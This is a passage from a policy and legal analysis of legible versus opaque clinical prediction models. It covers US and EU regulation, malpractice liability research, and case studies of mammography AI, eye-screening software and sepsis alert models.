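The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record systems, went further and made model cards compulsory for many tools, whether or not the FDA counted them as devices. More than 96% of American hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified systems, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

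From January 2025, health record vendors that supplied a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it. These covered who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, what data it had learned from, how well it performed, and how the developer had tested it and would maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that vendors had to use plain language and make the facts available on screen or through a link. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks.

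Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes ONC's definition of a predictive tool, which covered any model that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce an output such as a prediction or recommendation. Both a six-item logistic regression and a neural network met that definition. ONC required the same disclosures for each and did not ask for the model's weights, so a vendor gained nothing under this rule by choosing the legible model.

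ONC has now decided to remove these requirements. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed dropping 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revising seven others, including the one that contained the model cards. The final rule of October 2026 dropped only 14 criteria but still removed the model cards completely. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that vendors will no longer have to display the facts or follow the related rules on managing risk. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

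Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that ONC justified the change on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness in its proposal.

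Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some replied that the main readers were the hospital committees that choose and monitor software. This is a good objection, because committees, unlike a doctor on a night shift, have time to compare a vendor's tests with their own patients. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the cards "one of the most significant guardrails" at the federal level, according to HealthLeaders. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) argues for keeping the disclosures in a form computers can read and using them to monitor tools after hospitals adopt them. It warns that regulators will otherwise overlook generative tools.

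Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the loss of federal safeguards when it concludes that only the rule against discrimination is left for decision-support tools outside the FDA's device review. To qualify for the Cures Act exemption, a company still has to let doctors review the basis of its software's advice, and the FDA recommends disclosing many of the same facts. But the company normally decides whether it qualifies, without sending the FDA anything first. Hospitals that want all 31 facts will now have to require them in their contracts.

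### The European Union's AI Act

European device law has no exemption for software whose advice a doctor can review. A program that calculates a patient's risk to guide treatment normally counts as a medical device, even if it uses a published formula. Most such software falls into a risk class that requires an outside body to check the maker's evidence. Makers have to show that the software is safe and performs as they claim, but the model can be opaque.

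The AI Act, a 2024 law, adds another set of duties. Medical software that uses AI counts as "high-risk" if device law already requires an outside check. Three of the duties bear on legibility:

- Transparency: developers must make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks.
- Human oversight: developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Hospitals must give this job to people with the right training.
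- Explanation: people can ask for an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, covering the AI system's part in the decision and the main reasons for it.

None of these clearly requires a legible model. A radiologist may be able to interpret "suspected lung nodule, 82%" and overrule it without knowing how the network produced the number. The right to an explanation covers only the uses on a separate list in the Act, such as emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for essential public services, including health care. It does not cover medical devices in general, so a patient whose doctor uses AI to read an X-ray would usually have no such right under the Act.

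Some simple scores may not be covered by the AI Act. The Act defines AI partly by a system's ability to infer how to produce its outputs, and it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. An electronic Apgar score would almost certainly fall outside that definition. This gives developers a small reason to prefer simple rules, though they would still have to comply with medical device law.

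The main duties for medical devices have not started. The European Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025, and the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The National Law Review places medical devices in the second group, whose deadline was previously August 2027. The delay was meant partly to give companies access to technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. Systems already on sale by the new deadline will mostly be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

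Medical devices may yet get different treatment. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* calls this a more radical plan, which would remove AI medical devices from the high-risk rules unless the Commission later put some back. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, written after negotiators provisionally agreed to the delay, expected the revision of device law to settle the overlap between the two laws. A company planning a product for 2029 therefore can't be sure which of the Act's duties will apply.

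### Paperwork or lower accuracy

Suppose a company wants to predict who will have a heart attack within ten years. In this invented example, a legible regression using blood pressure, smoking and blood tests has an AUC of 0.76. Boosted trees using the same inputs reach 0.78, and a neural network that also uses the raw electrocardiogram reaches 0.82.

The Cures Act gives the company little reason to choose the regression over the boosted trees. The company can describe the inputs, data and tests for either model, though the regression makes it easier to show how the logic applied to a patient. ONC's disclosure rule gave the company no reason to prefer the regression. Under the AI Act, both models would probably count as AI, and the company would have to write instructions and plan for human oversight for either. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so it would be odd to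 read it as requiring the less accurate model.

The neural network, by contrast, is a device in the United States because it reads the heart tracing. In the 2025 financial year, the FDA's standard fee was about $24,000 for a 510(k) and $162,000 for a De Novo application, and testing and quality control can cost far more. To avoid these costs, a small company might leave the tracing out and accept an AUC of 0.78. The FDA's own heart example creates a similar incentive, because adding genetic data without established relevance would make that program a device.

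So American rules can lead a developer to accept lower accuracy, but mostly by discouraging certain inputs and urgent uses. The company in the example would give up 0.04 to avoid device regulation and could still sell boosted trees that no doctor can read. If it chose FDA review instead, it would have no regulatory reason to keep the model legible.

For most developers, the main burden of these rules is therefore paperwork. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS targets information blocking certification cuts in new rule* reports ONC's estimate that its original proposal would save developers 1.4 million hours of compliance work in the first year, about 4,000 hours each. That estimate covered all of ONC's proposed changes, not only those to model cards. Some of this paperwork is useful, because a hospital that knows where a vendor tested its model can judge whether the results are likely to hold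 for its own patients.

Europe could still become stricter. Technical standards may define "sufficiently transparent" in a way that is hard for opaque models to meet, and the new Product Liability Directive may give companies other reasons to document how their software works. But a strict standard would be hard to apply to medical imaging, where no legible model can do the same job, so regulators would probably have to accept explanations and performance tests instead.

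## Liability when a doctor follows or overrides a model

If a patient is harmed after a doctor follows or overrides a model, a court may have to decide who pays damages. Doctors who fear a lawsuit may avoid a model no matter how accurate it is, so negligence law could be one reason older, published scores have lasted.

### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and injured them as a result. Most of the argument is usually about whether the doctor failed to meet the duty. Courts compare what the doctor did with the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable clinician would have done in the same situation. A bad outcome is not enough to prove negligence, because a patient can die despite good care.

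In American malpractice cases, each side hires medical experts and a jury of laypeople decides which to believe. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with Germany, where courts usually appoint an independent expert whose opinion often settles the matter. American courts traditionally judged doctors by customary practice. Many states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, so a jury can find a common practice careless. Under either test, experts can cite a guideline as evidence of good care.

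Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, applied this standard to a doctor who gets advice from a model. The advice can be standard or unusual, right or wrong, and the doctor can follow or ignore it, which makes eight cases:

| Model's advice | Right or wrong? | Doctor's response | Patient | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Follows | Does well | No |
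| Standard care | Right | Ignores | Comes to harm | Yes |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows | Comes to harm | No |
| Standard care | Wrong | Ignores | Does well | No |
| Unusual care | Right | Follows | Does well | No |
| Unusual care | Right | Ignores | Comes to harm | No |
| Unusual care | Wrong | Follows | Comes to harm | Yes |
| Unusual care | Wrong | Ignores | Does well | No |

The patient is harmed in four cases, and the doctor is liable in the two where the care was unusual. Suppose a model recommends an unusual dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who always follows it will harm 20 patients, all of whom could win a lawsuit, while a doctor who always ignores it will harm 80, none of whom could. According to MedTech Dive, the three lawyers worried that doctors would therefore use AI only to confirm what they had already decided. They also expected the law to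 change if using AI became part of standard care.

On this analysis, the legally safest tool for a doctor is the one guidelines already endorse, which has usually been a published score. Suppose guidelines recommend an anticoagulant based on a patient's CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, but a more accurate, opaque model estimates a very low risk of stroke. A doctor who prescribes the drug has a good defence in the guideline if the patient bleeds, while one who follows the model and withholds the drug has to justify ignoring the guideline if the patient has a stroke. This protection comes from the endorsement and has little to do with legibility. A doctor who relies on FRAX gets much the same protection, because osteoporosis guidelines recommend it even though its weights are secret.

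### What mock jurors decide

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested whether ordinary people would judge doctors this way. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed comprehension checks. Participants read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer who gets advice from an AI system on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommends either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. The patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

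Tacconelli and colleagues, who included all three of the original researchers, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The table shows the average ratings, and a higher rating means a lower risk of liability:

| Advice and response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose advised, doctor accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
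| Standard dose advised, doctor rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose advised, doctor accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose advised, doctor rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The scheme of eight cases predicts that a doctor who rejects unusual advice and gives the standard dose will be safe from liability. In 2020, participants judged this doctor slightly less reasonable than one who gave the unusual dose on the model's advice. Later groups judged the two doctors about equally reasonable. So fear of being sued may be a weaker reason to refuse unusual advice than lawyers had assumed.

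Doctors who rejected standard advice got the lowest ratings in every group, but among Americans the penalty shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. All these ratings come from a single hypothetical case, with no opposing experts and no discussion among jurors. Most real claims also settle before trial, although both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

Radiologists who overrule a correct model seem to face a greater risk of liability. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 adults judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, compared with 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75% when the system had found it.

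Participants were more lenient toward the doctor when told how often the system was wrong. Among those told how often its all-clear results were mistaken, only a third sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleeding. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right.

The order of work also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors in which the AI always flagged the scan and the radiologist always disagreed. Nearly 75% found against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk by changing its routine or publicising error rates, without replacing an opaque model.

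### Whether legibility affects blame

None of these experiments varied the legibility of the model, but an older one used a legible tool, the Alvarado score, which adds up points for signs of appendicitis. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow sent a filmed malpractice trial to 1,000 American adults and got 655 usable replies, according to their 2006 conference abstract, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* The published article, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (2008), reports that using the score made no difference to the verdict. But among doctors whom jurors found liable, those who had defied the score were punished more harshly than those who had followed it. People can evidently penalize a doctor for overruling a tool that anyone can read, so the penalty for radiologists may have little to do with opacity.

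*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) comes closer to testing legibility. Participants read about an AI system that decided which patients to treat first, and some were told that it had learned its priorities without explicit rules from its developer. Being told this made no significant overall difference to how much they blamed the system, its developer or its user. But a model can learn from data and still be legible, as the pneumonia team's additive model was, so the study did not test legibility directly. The claim that liability pushes doctors towards legible models is still an inference.

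A legible model may make it easier for a doctor to defend overruling it. A doctor who overrules the Pneumonia Severity Index can tell a jury that it leaves out chronic lung disease, while one who overrules a neural network may have only a hunch to offer. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* points out that doctors who can't tell how a system reached its advice must either trust it like a knowledgeable colleague or largely ignore it. The American Medical Association said in 2019 that such doctors should not carry all the blame. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) quotes an article endorsing that view, under which full liability is inappropriate when an autonomous AI makes a diagnosis that the doctor would not be comfortable making alone.

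But legibility could also make a doctor's position worse. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, imagine a well-tested model that mistakes Covid-19 for a cold, so the doctor sends home a patient who needs a ventilator. A doctor who could follow the model's faulty reasoning deserves more of the blame than one who could not. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the example of a man who died of cardiac arrest six weeks after an algorithm assessed him without accounting for his family's many early cardiac deaths. If the algorithm had been a one-page score, the family's lawyer could have asked why the doctor didn't notice that it left out family history.

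### Court cases and contracts

The case law is sparse, according to Stanford HAI's summary of work by Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, who analysed 51 cases in which AI or other software had physically injured someone. In an interview with Stanford Health Policy, Mello described the signals from courts about AI itself as "pretty faint", but thought there were enough cases about ordinary software to suggest how courts would approach AI.

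Mello and Guha warn in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) that patients may struggle even to state a claim. In many American states, someone who blames a product's design must show that a safer design was possible. This is hard to show for a neural network if nobody can identify which part of it went wrong.

A 2018 American case that Yoon and colleagues describe shows how a medical expert's limited knowledge of programming can be an obstacle to a liability claim. A doctor prescribed a young woman two weight-loss drugs that a program had recommended, although they were unsafe for her, and she died. A medical expert argued that the doctor should have used independent judgement before passing on the program's advice. The trial court ruled for both the doctor and the software company because it thought the expert knew too little about programming, but an appeals court later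 overturned that ruling.

The appeal was right on this point, at least about the doctor. Anyone who knows the drugs can say that a doctor should not have prescribed them, even without knowing how the program works. A claim against the company is more likely to depend on the program's workings, which were secret. If this case is typical, opacity protects developers more than doctors, and patients will tend to sue the doctor.

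Hospitals can shift some of the risk through their contracts with vendors, which Mello and Guha recommend negotiating carefully. The main tool is an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. Suppose a patient wins $2 million from a hospital over a faulty sepsis alarm. With a full indemnity, the vendor pays. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at its annual fee of $200,000, the hospital pays the other $1.8 million. A hospital that can't inspect a model has good reason to demand a wider indemnity, so selling an opaque model could expose the vendor to more liability. But a vendor with few competitors can refuse the demand.

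### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) more directly makes opacity a legal problem for developers. It covers products that companies first market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (the original text had 9 December). Member states must pass their own laws to apply it, and Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet submitted a bill to parliament.

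Under the directive, software counts as a product, and a developer can be liable even if it wasn't careless. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A patient can't prove a defect merely by showing that a more accurate or more legible model was on sale.

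Two of the rules on evidence bear on opacity:

- Secrecy: once a patient has made a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, in a form that is easy to understand if that is proportionate. The court can keep trade secrets confidential, but if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, it must presume that the product was defective.
- Complexity: if proof is still excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court must then presume it, and the developer can try to prove otherwise.

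The introductory notes to the Council of the European Union's text of the directive mention machine learning as one source of complexity. Another is having to explain "the inner workings of an AI system" to prove what caused the injury. The patient does not have to explain why the system is hard to understand.

The developer is also less able to shift liability to others. It cannot limit by contract what it owes the patient, and a doctor's mistake does not reduce that amount. National law may, however, let the developer recover part of it from the doctor or hospital.

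National law still governs negligence claims against doctors. A separate European proposal on AI liability would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were split in October over bringing such rules back.

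### What opacity might cost a developer

Suppose a developer faces 40 claims a year over a sepsis model, each worth €200,000. In this invented example, 20% of claims succeed if the model is legible. If it is opaque, only 10% succeed under the ordinary burden of proof, because patients can't show what went wrong. With the presumption, 30% succeed, because patients need only show that a defect is likely and the developer struggles to prove otherwise:

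| Model | Yearly cost, ordinary burden of proof | Yearly cost, with the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | €1.6 million | €1.6 million |
| Opaque | €0.8 million | €2.4 million |

Choosing an opaque model over a legible one used to save this developer €0.8 million a year, but now costs it an extra €0.8 million. But a more accurate model should injure fewer people. If the opaque model reduced claims from 40 to 26, the developer would pay €1.56 million with the presumption, slightly less than it would for the legible model.

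The effect may be smaller in practice. A developer can rebut the presumption with thorough tests and good records, which may be cheaper than making the model legible. The presumption may also still apply to a legible model, because it is medically hard to determine whether an earlier alarm would have saved a patient with sepsis, even if the alarm came from a five-item score.

The first column of the table shows the main reason not to expect liability to reward legibility. Where patients have to prove the defect unaided, they can find the evidence in a legible model. A lawyer could show a jury the line in a pneumonia model that lowers the predicted risk for people with asthma. To find the same fault in a neural network, the lawyer would need access to the model and an expert who thought of testing it on patients with and without asthma. Unless a member state has removed it, the directive also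 includes a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. The developer of a legible model would struggle to use that defence for a fault visible in the model's list of weights.

But the developer can read that list before the patient's lawyer does, and a fault the developer corrects before selling the model can't lead to a claim.

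## Opaque models that medicine adopted

Regulators and courts generally don't require legible models, and hospitals use many opaque ones. Opaque models are still less common than regressions among tools that work from ordinary patient data. In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 tools from papers published up to March 2024. Logistic regression was the most common method, with 38 tools, ahead of random forests (25), boosted trees (18) and neural networks (12). The companies had not disclosed the method for five tools. The review left out scores that a doctor can add up by hand, so it understates how much medicine relies on legible models. But it counted tools rather than patients, and a few opaque products reach millions of people.

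### Mammography software before deep learning

Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms was one of the first opaque models to become routine in the United States. Mammograms are X-rays of the breast that radiologists use to look for early cancer. CAD marks suspicious areas, and the radiologist decides whether each one needs a closer look. According to *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*, the older systems measured image features that engineers had designed by hand, then used machine learning to classify them.

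The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, but by 2001 radiologists were using it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for mammograms read with CAD. By 2008 the share among Medicare patients was 74%. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes the increase to this payment, which Medicare introduced when low fees had left too few radiologists reading mammograms. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that over 92% of American facilities with digital mammography had CAD by 2016.

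Radiologists did not need to know how CAD worked, because they could look at each mark and judge it. Early studies, which ran the software on selected mammograms and counted how many known cancers it marked, were also encouraging. But Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, point out that nearly all the marks in ordinary practice are false. On the most optimistic estimate, for every 1,000 women, CAD would help find one extra cancer and radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks.

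Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 mammograms that American radiologists had read with CAD and 129,807 that they had read without it, then used cancer registries to see which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way, though with CAD more of these were growths confined to the milk ducts, some of which never become dangerous. The United States was spending more than $400 million a year on the software.

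This was not a randomised trial, so clinics with CAD may have differed from the others. But 107 of the radiologists had worked both with and without CAD, and they caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup. One possible reason for the lower rate with CAD is that radiologists can check the marks the software makes but have no mark to check where it misses a cancer. In an earlier study by Taplin and colleagues, radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible lesions if CAD had not marked them.

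In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton asked Congress to stop paying for CAD and argued that wide investment in new medical technology should wait for large studies of its real effect. Medicare has since folded the extra payment for CAD into its ordinary mammogram fee.

### Deep learning and the MASAI trial

Deep neural networks learn their own features from the images, so even their developers can't list what the networks measure. These networks are harder to interpret than the old CAD systems, but much better evidence supports them.

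Kristina Lång and colleagues at Lund University ran the MASAI trial within Sweden's screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In 2021 and 2022 they randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this approach cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

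The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or 82 cancers against 93. News reports called this a 12% reduction, but it could easily be due to chance, because the results were consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The team had planned to call AI-supported screening no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and they narrowly did.

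The other results look quite different from those for the old software:

| Study | Cancers caught, with software | Cancers caught, without | Healthy women cleared, with software | Healthy women cleared, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues, older CAD | 85.3% | 87.3% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| MASAI, deep learning | 80.5% | 73.8% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Only figures within a row are comparable, because MASAI followed women for two years rather than one and its comparison group had two readers.

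The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant, but it partly reflects how researchers calculate the figure. In earlier MASAI results, screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. Adding the interval cancers brings the totals to 420 and 355, which gives 80.5% and 73.8%. Because the trial assigned women at random, about the same number in each group should have had cancer, so most of the 65 extra cancers in the AI group would probably otherwise have been found later or never. Finding a dangerous cancer two years early can save a life, but some of these may never have caused trouble, and treating those would be pointless. Lund University reports that the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited.

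A radiologist can check the software's marks against the image, but checking its decision that one reader is enough would require a second reader, which is the work the software is meant to save. The trial tested this way of assigning readers on about 53,000 women, so radiologists do not have to take it on trust. Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening, and Lång expects more to follow.

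### Eye screening without a doctor

In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, but IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, gives a result without any doctor seeing the image. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness if untreated. A staff member in an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and the software returns either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to test again in a year.

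Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the main test in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten American clinics and compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which had more detailed images. The team had agreed beforehand that the software had to detect at least 85% of the people with more than mild disease and clear at least 82.5% of the others. Among the 819 people with complete results, it detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. The FDA authorised the software in April 2018.

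The system has separate detectors for particular kinds of damage, such as small haemorrhages, so it is less opaque than a network trained only on whole images. But the staff who use it are not trained to judge a retina, so an explanation would help them little. They rely on the trial and on the specialist who sees the patients it refers.

That second safeguard catches false positives but not missed cases. Suppose 1,000 people have the test and 100 of them have the disease. At the trial's rates, the software would refer 87 of those 100, along with about 84 people without the disease. The specialist would soon find out which of them have it. The other 13 people with the disease would get a negative result, and nobody would look at their eyes again until the next test.

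The maker carries malpractice insurance for the system's results, which removes one of doctors' worries about opaque advice. The software also reaches people who would otherwise miss the test. In a randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024), 164 young people with diabetes either had the AI test during a clinic visit or received the usual referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the first group had been tested, compared with 22% of the second.

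AI screening for diabetic eye disease remained uncommon despite good trials. Wu and colleagues searched a large database of American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found only 15,097 for this screening, though tens of millions of Americans have diabetes and should have their eyes checked regularly.

### Epic's sepsis model

Image software has no legible alternative, but many hospitals chose an opaque model to detect sepsis even though they had legible options, including several short warning scores.

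Epic Systems released its first sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression, a standard example of a legible model, but Epic kept it proprietary. It spread to hundreds of hospitals because it came with records software they already had. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* puts Epic's share at 56% of American hospitals and health systems. Managers also had a reason to want some kind of sepsis alert, because the federal government has required hospitals since 2015 to report how well they follow a sepsis treatment protocol. The evidence for the model came mostly from Epic, and many health systems install such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

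Researchers at Michigan independently tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The model's AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's own figures. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, only 843 of which (12%) involved sepsis. It caught only 183 sepsis cases that doctors had not treated with antibiotics in good time.

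Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic had miscalculated. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. This is easiest once they already suspect it, and the model's inputs even included antibiotics.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time over their whole stay. This fell to 62% when the model used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, close to guessing, when it used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

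This is the best example here of why legibility is useful in practice. A doctor reading the formula could have seen that it included antibiotics and asked why a patient would be taking them before anyone suspected an infection. The error is of the same kind as the asthma rule and about as easy to spot. Epic gave customers an information sheet, so the secrecy may not have been complete, but the flaw became widely known only when outsiders tested the model, about three years after its release.

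Epic's second version, which replaced the regression with boosted trees, is harder to interpret but clearly better. At the four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation*, the old model had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one had 0.82 to 0.92 on the same patients. Some of the gain must come from local training and Epic's corrections to the training data rather than from complexity. False alarms remain common. With the alert set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

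The new version's accuracy still depends partly on doctors' suspicions. When Dutta and colleagues tested it silently at hospitals around Boston, its AUC was 0.89. The AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactic acid test, a common first step when someone suspects sepsis.

There is little evidence that patients benefit. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, compared one health system before and after doctors could see Epic's alerts. In the four months afterwards, 1.21% of inpatients died, while the researchers would have expected 1.82% without the alerts. A one-third reduction in deaths from all causes is implausible, because sepsis is involved in only about a third of hospital deaths and the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those. Something else probably changed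 at the same time.

By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after Wong and colleagues published their results.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University's hospital system deliberately gave up legibility when it built its own sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch. A group of its doctors had asked for help with sepsis in 2015, after an earlier alert system tired out the staff without helping patients. Sepsis Watch went live in the emergency department on 5 November 2018. It uses a recurrent neural network, a type designed for data that arrive over time, to update every patient's risk each hour from their medical history, vital signs, test results and drugs.

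In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) write that clinical leaders were willing to trade legibility for performance. The leaders most wanted a high proportion of the alerts to be correct. They thought legibility mattered little for sepsis because it has many causes but the treatment is largely the same for all of them, so a doctor who knew why a patient's risk was high would still give antibiotics and fluids.

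*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) also compares opaque models with laboratory tests. Most doctors could not say exactly how a blood test works, but they know how often it is wrong, and they trust the laboratory because regulators check it. The comparison resembles Alex John London's argument about drugs and is open to Grote's objection that a model may fail in a new hospital. The Duke team addressed this by testing the model at their own hospital.

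For three months they ran it on live patients without showing the results to the staff treating them, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to decide where to set the alert threshold. They also changed who received the alerts. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team now watches a tablet and phones the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient. On an average day there were about seven such patients, plus 14 who already met the criteria for sepsis. Patients go on the treatment list only after the doctor has reviewed the case and agreed.

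Much of the remaining work was persuasion. In the last weeks before the launch, the developers stayed in the background while doctors and nurses who had helped design the tool promoted it to their colleagues. The team planned reports on particular cases for frontline staff, who cared more about individual patients than about the statistics managers saw. Nobody used the words "artificial intelligence" in any presentation. The project took about 8,000 hours of paid staff time, not counting students and trainees.

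Although the hospital would not give up accuracy for legibility, the team did give up a little to save engineering work. They launched a simpler version of the network, without one of its two main components, because the full version performed only slightly better.

Opaque sepsis tools have met more resistance at other hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes interviews by Joshi and colleagues with 21 leaders at 15 American medical centres, who reported more distrust and confusion about machine-learning tools than about rule-based ones. Duke may have needed its nurses and telephone calls to overcome such distrust.

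Sepsis Watch spread to Duke's two community hospitals in June 2019, and the Duke Institute for Health Innovation licensed the model to the company Cohere Med. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model on 205,005 emergency visits at Summa Health, a community health system. Its AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites, so it kept its accuracy outside Duke much better than Epic's first model had in outside tests. The testers included the tool's developers and employees of Cohere Med, so they were not fully independent.

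It is less clear whether Sepsis Watch saves lives. HIMSS, a health technology association, says deaths from sepsis at Duke fell by 31%, but it gives no study design and credits its own certification scheme with guiding the work. Duke's registered study had no control group. Better nursing attention to sepsis could have lowered deaths by itself, much as the paper forms in Leeds improved the diagnosis of abdominal pain.

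### Doctors and language models

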